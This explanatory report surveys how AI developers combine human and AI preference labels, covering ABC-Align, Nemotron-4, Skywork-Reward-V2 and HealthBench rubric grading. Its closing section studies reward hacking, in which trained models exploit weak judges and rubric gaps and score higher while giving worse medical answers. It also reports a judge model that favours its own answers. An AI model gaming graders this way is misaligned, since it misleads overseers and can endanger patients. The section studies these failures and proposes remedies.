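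After a first trial on simulated preferences, Frankel and colleagues tested ABC-Align on a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B, training only the final scoring layer. They used a Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs, kept the original labels on 1% of them (nearly 800), and reversed a random 20% of the labels on the rest. Preference accuracy was 77% with ABC-Align and 64% with the retained original labels alone. PP-SSL, an unbiased correction that tunes λ during training, reached 70%.

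Randomly reversing labels favours a method that tolerates bias. A harder test used labels from other models. Their disagreements with the original labels were concentrated on features such as length and formatting. The original labels covered 5% of the pairs.

| AI labeller | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | Both kinds mixed | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
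| Qwen 2.5 0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Model with an untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align came first in every row. In the last row, it gained five points even with AI labels that agreed with the originals half the time, and so contained no information about which response is better. This may be because lowering *a* also shrinks the noisy signal from the original labels, which can help when the training set is small, however accurate the AI's labels are. If so, part of the gain in the other rows may have the same cause, and training more cautiously on the original labels alone might achieve it. Oddly, the labeller with 74% agreement produced a better reward model than the one with 82%.

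Frankel and colleagues used DPO to train all the parameters of Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, with a random 10% of the AI labels reversed. With original labels on 5% of the pairs, ABC-Align reached 72% preference accuracy on held-out pairs, against 69% for PP-SSL and 64% for the original labels alone. Original labels alone reached 68% when they covered 30% of the pairs. ABC-Align therefore appears to need less than a sixth as many original labels, but UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4, not people. On school mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers, ABC-Align led PP-SSL by 1.5 to 2 points. None of these tests used new human labels or human comparisons of the finished models.

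Another limitation of the formula for a* is that it minimises the average error in the training signal regardless of what the remaining bias rewards. With 10 human labels, 91% of the AI's bias would remain, and if that bias favoured padding or flattery, training could amplify it. For safety-related labels, a developer may prefer a noisier signal without that bias. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that gradually removes the remaining bias during training.

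### How many items people should rate

So far the number of human labels has been fixed. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many to buy when the aim is an unbiased average, such as a win rate, at the lowest cost. The AI rates every item, and people rate each one with probability p. If people choose items to rate at random, the best value is

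p = √[ (cost of an AI rating / cost of a human rating) × E / (V − E) ]

E is the average squared difference between the AI's rating and the human one, and V is the variance of the human ratings. For a yes-or-no judgement, E is the share of items on which the AI and the human disagree. If E is nearly as large as V, the formula no longer applies and people should rate every item.

The table applies this to evenly split preferences, for which V is 0.25. It assumes that an AI rating costs $0.06 and a human rating costs either $0.67 or $4. The first two prices come from Google's RLAIF estimate, and $4 is what one medical project paid its physicians per rating. Savings are relative to the cost of reaching the same precision with human ratings alone.

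| AI and people disagree on | People rate, at $0.67 | Saving | Physicians rate, at $4 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of items | 15% | 49% | 6% | 69% |
| 10% | 24% | 25% | 10% | 47% |
| 15% | 37% | 7% | 15% | 27% |
| 20% | 100% | none | 24% | 10% |

At 20% disagreement and $0.67, the formula gives a p of 60%, but it assumes that the developer pays for an AI rating on every item, and using no AI ratings is slightly cheaper. At these prices, AI ratings save money only when disagreement is below about 17%. The break-even point was 35% in the calculation for random errors because that calculation assumed the AI had no systematic bias, which this method does not require.

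GPT-4o disagreed with the reference labels on 21% to 25% of pairs in the RLTHF experiment, so its yes-or-no verdicts would save nothing at $0.67. Asking the judge for a probability instead can increase the saving. If a judge is right 75% of the time and always assigns its choice a 75% probability, E falls from 0.25 to 0.19, and the saving with physicians at $4 rises from zero to 14%. Tuning λ would have a similar effect, since this method applies the whole correction.

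People can also concentrate on the items that the AI probably rated badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that p, the probability that a person rates an item, should rise with the square root of the AI's expected squared error on that item, up to a cut-off beyond which people rate everything. Below the cut-off, an item with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to go to a person. Dividing each human correction by p keeps the average unbiased, because errors found on supposedly easy items, which people check less often, then count for more.

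The gain from choosing which items humans label depends on how much difficulty varies between items. If the AI is equally unreliable on all of them, choosing is no better than picking at random. The developer also has to know where the AI is likely to be wrong, and Angelopoulos and colleagues name two practical obstacles, poor uncertainty estimates and the lack of any human ratings to learn from at the start. In the PAC labelling experiments, GPT-4o's stated confidence was a weak guide to its errors, so a developer relying on it should expect savings closer to those from random selection.

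## Two developers' published pipelines: Nemotron-4 and Skywork-Reward-V2

Much of the evidence so far comes from simulations in which researchers looked up existing labels instead of collecting new ones. NVIDIA and Skywork AI had people label data for models they released, and both published their methods. NVIDIA tuned a chat model with about 20,000 human-annotated items. Skywork trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs after people had checked a small fraction of its data, probably around 100,000 pairs.

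### Nemotron-4: 20,000 human items and a reward model

NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B, a family of large open models, in June 2024. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says that over 98% of the alignment data was synthetic and that humans annotated about 20,000 items. Half of these were examples for the model to imitate. The other half was HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings that NVIDIA used both to train a reward model and in preference training.

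The 98% figure depends heavily on synthetic coding examples. Training used about 800,000 of these, 200,000 general examples to imitate, and preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000 pairs. The 20,000 human items make up 1.4% of that total, or about 3% if the coding examples are excluded. The 20,000 may be too low, because NVIDIA also added outside datasets, some of them human-annotated, and doesn't state whether the count includes them.

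HelpSteer2 had more influence than its size suggests because the reward model trained on it labelled far more data. The reward model scores each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then combines the five scores in a weighted sum. NVIDIA found this better than learning from pairs alone at separating helpful answers from merely long ones. Several models then answered each prompt, and NVIDIA used the reward model's scores to pick the preferred response. Most of the 300,000 pairs in the larger preference set were labelled this way, giving about 30 training pairs for each human-rated item. For mathematics and for instructions such as "answer in three paragraphs", NVIDIA used an answer key or a program to pick the preferred response.

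In earlier rounds, an LLM judge had compared each pair in both orders, and NVIDIA kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts. NVIDIA switched to the reward model after comparing the two on RewardBench, a public test of preference accuracy. The reward model, trained on 10,000 human-rated items, scored 87% on the hardest chat pairs, while the LLM judge scored 54%. Using GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge would have narrowed the gap in mid-2024 but not closed it, since NVIDIA's table lists them at 70% and 81%.

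Trained annotators also compared the finished model with a version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts. Nemotron won 28.2% of the comparisons, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%. These percentages fit 408 judgements, three per prompt, so the lead would be 12 judgements and could easily be chance. The result is respectable for a model trained with so little human data, but it doesn't show how much that data contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model with LLM judges alone, or with many more human labels.

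### NVIDIA bought more human labels, from specialists

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's next dataset, which has 40,476 human-labelled pairs, more than four times the 9,125 in its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. This growth suggests that AI labels had not made people unnecessary. More than half of the pairs came from subjects or languages for which NVIDIA required labellers to have some expertise.

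| Type of task | Pairs | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None |
| Code | 8,857 | Experience in software engineering |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | A relevant degree |

Over 6,400 people took part, and three to five of them judged each pair and briefly explained their choices. They could search the internet but not use LLMs. For each pair, NVIDIA kept the three judgements that agreed best, and it dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. The remaining labels agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but this filtering raised the figure above the annotators' raw agreement.

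Wang and colleagues give several reasons for keeping human labellers. They knew of no evidence on how well an LLM acting as a specialist matches a real one. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, despite having the strongest models. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4, so there can be a legal reason to pay people even where the AI labels are good enough.

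NVIDIA reused the same human labels for later models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement instead of producing only a number. NVIDIA trained it to reproduce the preferences in HelpSteer3, in synthetic safety data and in part of a public collection of user votes from Arena. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. During its reinforcement learning, the reward model compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and an adjustment for length keeps the answers from getting longer. NVIDIA has also published the generative reward models used for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

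NVIDIA's stock of human preference labels therefore grew after Nemotron-4. The human share of the data is a less useful measure for these models, because reinforcement learning generates new responses throughout training and leaves no fixed dataset to measure it against. The labels also cover a narrower part of the training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists RLHF as one stage for the larger model, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as competitive programming. The smaller model, Lightning, had no RLHF stage.

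People can also contribute tasks instead of labels. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) further trained NVIDIA's finished model on five sets of tasks that experts had built for Surge AI, a data vendor. Nobody had to label individual responses, because they were graded by a program or against a rubric. Training on office tasks made the model more likely to look for information before acting. The share of test tasks in which it never opened the inbox or the Slack messages fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, names prompts and difficult tasks as the other main use of human data today.

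### What people checked for Skywork

Skywork had a narrower aim than NVIDIA, and its main product was a set of eight reward models. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs, and the quality of the labels varied. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the team used a small number of human judgements to sort this collection.

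The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs. Before people saw a pair, language models wrote a description of it that gave the task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and a guideline for judging that pair. People who checked 500 of the descriptions found the task type correct in 96% and rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5.

Fewer than 20 trained annotators then decided which response was better. Unlike NVIDIA's annotators, they could consult leading LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They had to use a search engine to check facts and an LLM to run code. LLMs also pre-checked many of the objective pairs in batches. Skywork forbade annotators from leaving the decision entirely to an LLM, and it still classes the results as human annotation. But some of these labels must repeat LLM mistakes that the annotators didn't notice.

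The team called the human-verified labels gold and the LLM judges' labels silver. It trained a reward model on silver labels and tested it on gold ones, then looked in the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the response people preferred, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

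The team added eight new pairs for each wrong prediction by the reward model, four for a correct one at 60% confidence, and one for a correct one at 90%. LLM judges labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each judge voted several times, and the team combined the votes within each model and then across models. The team ran this cycle eight times. RLTHF used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs people should label, whereas Skywork used human labels to find the reward model's errors and gave most of the extra labelling to LLMs.

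### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

No person labelled anything in the second stage, which had to decide which existing labels to trust among the remaining 39 million or so pairs. The team used the best reward model from the first stage and a new "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. The team kept a pair if its label matched the gold model's choice and also matched the choice of either the best first-stage model or the LLM judges. The judges were needed only where the best first-stage model disagreed with the label, and about five million pairs passed without any new labelling.

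The team kept about 26 million of the 40 million pairs. For an experimental reward model, it also reversed labels in the discarded 14 million and added those pairs to the training data.

In a check on random samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two of Skywork's older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%. An 86% agreement rate implies that people would dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels, though two people would also disagree with each other about many of them.

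Skywork reports only that there were fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs. The true number is probably much lower, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is 0.3% to 0.5% of the final dataset, whereas 500,000 would be 1.9%. At the estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the human work would have cost $8,000 to $84,000, though some of the annotators were authors who worked without pay.

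The team also suggests how a developer might spend $50,000, assuming $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for a pair labelled by guided judges and $0.01 for a filtered pair. Its plan includes 50,000 human-verified pairs for $25,000, 500,000 judge-labelled pairs for another $25,000 and several million filtered pairs, but the first two purchases use the whole budget. The $50,000 could instead cover 50,000 human-verified pairs, 200,000 judge-labelled pairs and 1.5 million filtered pairs.

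### Separating people, judges and quantity

In tests on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data did not improve on the first reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The team also ran the first stage's filtering without human guidance, which few developers have done. The table shows average scores on reward-model benchmarks.

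| Training data | At the start | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| LLM judges and reward model, without people | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| People and guided judges | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| People and guided judges, with rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, filtering without people scored two points higher than no curation, and filtering with people scored nearly seven points higher. Reversing the rejected labels added four more points with human guidance but almost none without it, presumably because the unguided judges had rejected many correct labels.

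The run without people still had some human influence, because it filtered the same pairs, which human-labelled errors had helped to select, and used reward models from the main project. A fully automatic pipeline might therefore have done worse. The test also stopped before the second stage, so it doesn't show how much human guidance matters once there are tens of millions of pairs.

A smaller experiment on one round of data gives a similar ranking. Filtering by LLM judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

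However, human curation did well only when the annotators had help. When they saw just the conversation and the two responses, they raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With the LLM-written descriptions it reached 72.1, and with the full procedure, which included search engines and LLMs, it reached 74.2. Each version used a different set of pairs, and differences between sets could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is within the noise. The experiment supports having people work with AI tools, but provides little support for the quick, unaided judgements that crowd workers gave in the early preference datasets.

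The two companies' annotators differed, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with NVIDIA's ban on LLMs. A software engineer judging code may need an LLM less than a generalist does. Skywork's team notes that its annotators weren't experts in every kind of mathematics and code, and that LLMs with tools were the only practical option for some specialist questions without paying for experts. NVIDIA's ban also keeps human labels independent of AI ones, which matters if the developer later wants to measure a judge's errors against the human labels.

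The team also relabelled its human-verified pairs by different methods and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLM judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People without tools beat the unguided judges by 13 points on subjective pairs but by only 6 on objective ones. This fits the idea that human labels are most useful for questions that facts can't settle. The two highest scores are less impressive than they look, because the reference labels came from people using LLMs under the same rules. The examples in the last row also came from the same collection as the reference labels.

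Judges have improved since the first rounds, and the team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale. The pooled judges from the whole project, including later ones with web search, averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks. The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 85.8, and the experimental one with reversed labels scored 88.6. The pooled judges were ahead on tests of correctness but behind on the test of real human preferences, where they scored 75.7 and the two reward models scored 77.3 and 79.8. A new run without people, using only these stronger judges, might lose much less than the original one did.

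### From benchmark scores to better models

Skywork's best standard reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across the benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. A version with only 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2. The largest improvement was on RM-Bench pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style. Skywork's model chose correctly on 86.5% of these, compared with 54.0% for the previous leader.

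High scores on a single benchmark can be misleading. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 reward model led RewardBench in 2024 with 92.0%, but scored 69.5% on RM-Bench, a later and harder test. Skywork's researchers found that once models scored above about 80% on RewardBench, further gains often failed to carry over to other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues point out that some of RewardBench's reference labels came from GPT-4, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with another AI.

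Skywork also tested its reward models against human choices on an internal set of response pairs. Its best standard model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test may share its guidelines with the training data, which would favour Skywork's model. The test also did not have people compare responses from language models trained with these reward models.

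The team used four reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They evaluated the trained language models only on automatic benchmarks, averaging each result over four tests of chat ability.

| Reward model used in training | Its average on reward-model benchmarks | Trained Llama | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
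| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models produced better language models in both columns, and the best results slightly exceeded those of the official chat versions of Llama and Qwen (40.2 and 51.2). But the size of the gain is hard to predict from reward-model benchmarks. The two earlier reward models differ by 2.1 points on those benchmarks, and switching between them improved Qwen by 3.1 points, while the next 14.6 benchmark points improved it by only 3.3. The comparison covers four reward models and used no human evaluators, so it is encouraging evidence that the curated labels help, but it doesn't measure how much difference users would notice.

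### Human labels inside the AI judges

The counts of 20,000 and roughly 100,000 cover only the labels that each developer collected for the project. The AI judges had already been trained on other people's labels, which neither count includes. Wang and colleagues describe RLHF as an important part of training open models from DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and Skywork used judges from all three families. Skywork's best reward model also started from a Llama model that Meta had already aligned, and NVIDIA's generative reward model for Nemotron-Cascade 2 started from Qwen3.

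Skywork's data contained further human labels, which came with some of the public datasets it collected. The team put all of these human-labelled pairs in the first stage but counted only the pairs that its own annotators had verified.

These omissions may not matter to a developer working today. Developers who use the judges pay nothing extra for the earlier labels, so the published counts are a fair guide to how many new labels a similar project would need. But the counts understate how many human labels the whole process has used, and they may not apply to a task on which the judges' makers collected little human feedback, such as applying one hospital's own rules.

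The starting model also affects the results. With the same 26 million pairs, the Llama-based 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8, while the Qwen-based model of the same size averaged 79.3. This 6.5-point difference is larger than the 4.8 points that human guidance added in the eight-round test without reversed labels. Part of the difference could come from human labels in Llama's earlier training, or from something unrelated to labels. Outsiders can't settle this by counting labels because, as Lambert notes, nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models.

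## Paying experts for grading criteria instead of labels: HealthBench

NVIDIA and Skywork paid people to judge individual responses, and each judgement applied only to the responses the annotator saw. An expert can instead write one list of what a good answer to a question must contain, and an LLM judge can check any number of responses against it. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025 with criteria written by physicians. Researchers have since used its criteria, and similar lists written by AI, to set rewards in training.

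Reusable criteria are attractive for reinforcement learning because training keeps producing new responses to grade. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, gives a rare figure for the cost of grading. Its training run used about 320 prompts, with roughly 2,400 expert-curated criteria in total. Over 50 training steps, a small language model wrote about 12,800 responses, and Gemini 3 Flash graded them for about $12, or a tenth of a cent each. Having physicians compare the same responses in pairs would have cost about $25,600 at the $4 a pair that one medical project paid. The $12 doesn't include the cost of writing the criteria.

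### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries to develop HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations about health, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion concerns accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication or following instructions.

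Every conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply. A criterion carries up to 10 points if it describes something the reply should do, and as few as −10 if it describes an error or a danger. An LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each one. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation, give the formula:

score = total points of the criteria met / total of the positive points

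A model's overall score is the average across conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

For the user message "My baby has a fever", *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a physician-written criterion that the reply should not bury the referral to medical care in a long text. The following invented list shows how the points work.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States clearly when to seek emergency care | +10 |
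| Asks how old the baby is | +6 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 |

A reply that explains in plain language when to seek emergency care but also recommends aspirin gets 6 of 20 possible points (10 + 4 − 8), or 30%. Unlike a preference label, the criteria also show what was wrong with the reply.

### How well the judge agrees with physicians

OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians on 34 widely applicable criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the data, which contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Two physicians judged most cases.

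The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them on 77% of verdicts. HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies "met" and "not met" separately and averages the two results. A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

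That standard is fairly low, because two physicians agree on only 77.5% of cases. If every case had a right answer and physicians made independent mistakes, a perfect judge would agree with any one physician on about 87% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects disagreement among physicians, not a weakness of the model. Disagreement must explain some of the score, but this calculation suggests that a better judge could still score higher. There is less room for improvement if many cases have no single right answer.

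Differences in how strict the physicians are explain only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The rest depends on the particular response and criterion, or on chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the rest is due to chance.

Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer. A developer could therefore get somewhat more consistent verdicts by filling in the missing facts, though this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

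Later projects found similar or better agreement. In a study by Hisada and colleagues, two Japanese physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, the judge scored 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, each on 82,500 verdicts. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's because the criteria and responses differ. The choice of judge also matters. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) added errors to HealthBench answers and graded the results with three strong models from different families, and the models did not always agree on which answer was better.

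### Judges choosing between whole answers

Without expert criteria, recent LLM judges have sometimes agreed poorly with specialists. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had LLM judges and medical specialists compare the same pairs of answers, then measured how closely their rankings of the AI tools agreed. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The last column gives the share of pairs of tools that the judge and specialists ranked in the same order, calculated from tau assuming no ties.

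| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs of tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |
| Several judges combined | −0.067 | 47% |

The judges usually agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and combining the judges didn't help. All the judges tended to overstate the winner's lead. A ranking can change a lot when tools are close in quality, so these figures don't show how often a judge would pick the wrong answer from a pair.

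Other medical evidence is more favourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though agreement varies widely between tasks, rubrics and models. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2026 evaluation in which reliability was 0.47 for a panel of LLMs and 0.43 for clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They suspect that the panel's higher score reflects greater consistency rather than better judgement.

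In mental health, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which general-purpose judges agreed very little with human raters. It suggests that the 10-point scale and broad criteria not specific to any condition may explain the low agreement. For *MindTailor* (2026), a system for emotional support, pairs of LLM judges chose the same winner in 82% to 91% of comparisons without ties. Such agreement doesn't replace a comparison with human raters, because judges often share mistakes.

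Public evidence on law is thinner. LegalRewardBench's comparison with people, for example, covered fewer than 70 pairs.

These studies don't prove that criteria make judges more accurate, because agreement on one criterion is a different measure from agreement on a whole answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested this more directly by taking practitioner-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, making a worse version of each, and having judges of several sizes score both versions, with and without criteria. With criteria, every judge picked the better answer more often, and the smallest judges improved most. However, flaws added on purpose may be easier to describe in criteria than the differences between two ordinary answers.

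### Training on physicians' criteria and on AI-written ones

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rewards based on physicians' criteria with rewards based on AI-written criteria. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on another 1,000. GPT-4o-mini gave each response one overall score based on the full list of criteria, and that score was the reward.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
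|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating by the judge, without criteria | 23.9% |
| Overall rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' criteria worked much better than a general rating, but AI-written criteria did about as well when the AI had a reference answer. The 1.1-point difference between the two sets of criteria is too small to rank them, since another run in the paper with the same kind of AI-written criteria scored 37.2%. Expert knowledge still helped, but an expert could perhaps supply it by writing or approving one good answer instead of a list of criteria.

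Even the reference answer may not be necessary. When GPT-4o wrote the criteria without one, the trained model scored 34.2%, close to the result with physicians' criteria. The test should have favoured the model trained on physicians' criteria, because it used criteria that physicians had written for other HealthBench prompts. But no physicians judged the trained models' answers. GPT-4o-mini graded them and had also supplied the rewards during training, so some of the gains may come from exploiting its mistakes.

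Human and AI criteria differed more in other tests. *RubricBench* (2026) measured how well judges evaluate responses with each. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8% with no criteria and 57.8% with criteria it had written itself. Human-written criteria brought a further gain of about 26%, and the gain was similar for small judges and the strongest reasoning models. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that AI-written criteria captured some of the general intent of HealthBench's but missed much of the clinical detail. The AI wrote criteria closer to the human ones when it was shown criteria for similar questions.

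These findings are compatible with Gunjal and colleagues' result. A weak 7-billion-parameter model has many obvious faults, which criteria can correct even if they miss the finer points. A stronger model may already satisfy the obvious criteria, so the details that experts add could matter more. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the training comparison on a current frontier model.

Having experts revise an AI's draft is cheaper. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, where some of the original criteria give the wrong emergency number, drug or screening programme. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and proposed a new version of each criterion. Specialists accepted 80.7% of its proposals, kept a plain translation in 14.5% of cases and rewrote 4.4% themselves. Two other physicians then approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes.

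Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same criteria again, so the adaptation made a difference. But the specialists were adapting criteria that other physicians had already chosen and weighted, so their low rewriting rate doesn't show that an AI could choose the criteria itself. Reviewers may also overlook what a fluent draft leaves out.

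### Higher scores and worse answers

A language model in training can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems by training Qwen 2.5 7B with a weak judge and a strong one. The medical training used about 12,500 prompts with criteria from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical verdicts, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

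Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met and measured the share on which all three panel members disagreed with it. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. Many of these mistakes occurred when a criterion had two requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. With GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores kept rising under the strong judge. Under the weak judge, they peaked at 29.3%, and the model then lost a quarter of its gain.

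A stronger judge could not fix gaps in the criteria. When the panel could see the criteria, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. When it compared the same answers without the criteria, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly a point lower for accuracy and three points lower for conciseness.

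About 90% of the criteria's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The split in HealthBench is more even, at 76% and 22.5%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it could be wrong.

The panel's preference for the untrained model isn't conclusive, because some judges agreed poorly with medical specialists when comparing whole answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports a test based on physicians' own criteria, grading Qwen3-4B on two parts of HealthBench before and after training it on medical prompts from RubricHub. The score on the criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on the broader criteria that physicians had agreed on, which cover whether the reply gets the main decision right, fell from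 54.1 to 26.0.

The trained model's answers were four times as long. Its reply to the message about the baby was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' broader criteria, including the one about burying the referral. Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the broader criteria unchanged, so length alone didn't explain the problem.

A better explanation is that the points add up, so several minor items can outweigh an important one. Suppose a clear emergency referral earns 10 points and five minor pieces of advice earn 4 each. A reply with only the referral scores 10 out of 30, while one with only the minor advice scores 20. Adding a reminder about drinking water is much easier for a small model than recognising an emergency, so training pushes it towards the reminder. In a test on 300 answers from before training, naming one more relevant item raised the reward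 by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives points only if the answer meets all the criteria in a group. If the referral shares a group with two pieces of minor advice, an answer without the referral loses 18 of the 30 points. Each group also includes a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. ProRubric raised the score on the broader criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the ordinary HealthBench score from 32.1 to 35.0. The trained model still did much worse than the untrained one on the broader criteria. An LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers on both sets of criteria, so even the broader set doesn't show what physicians would think of them.

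Training the model to imitate good answers avoided the problem. Qwen3-4B trained on RubricHub's example answers, without reinforcement learning, scored higher than the untrained model on the broader criteria. On HealthBench, it scored about three points higher than the version trained with ordinary rubric rewards. Imitation did poorly in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, and the difference may come from the quality or number of the example answers.

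These failures involved small models and mostly AI-written training criteria, so they don't show that expert criteria would fail in the same way. But they suggest that an expert's time is better spent identifying the most important decision and the errors that should disqualify an answer than adding more criteria.

### What developers buy from experts in 2026

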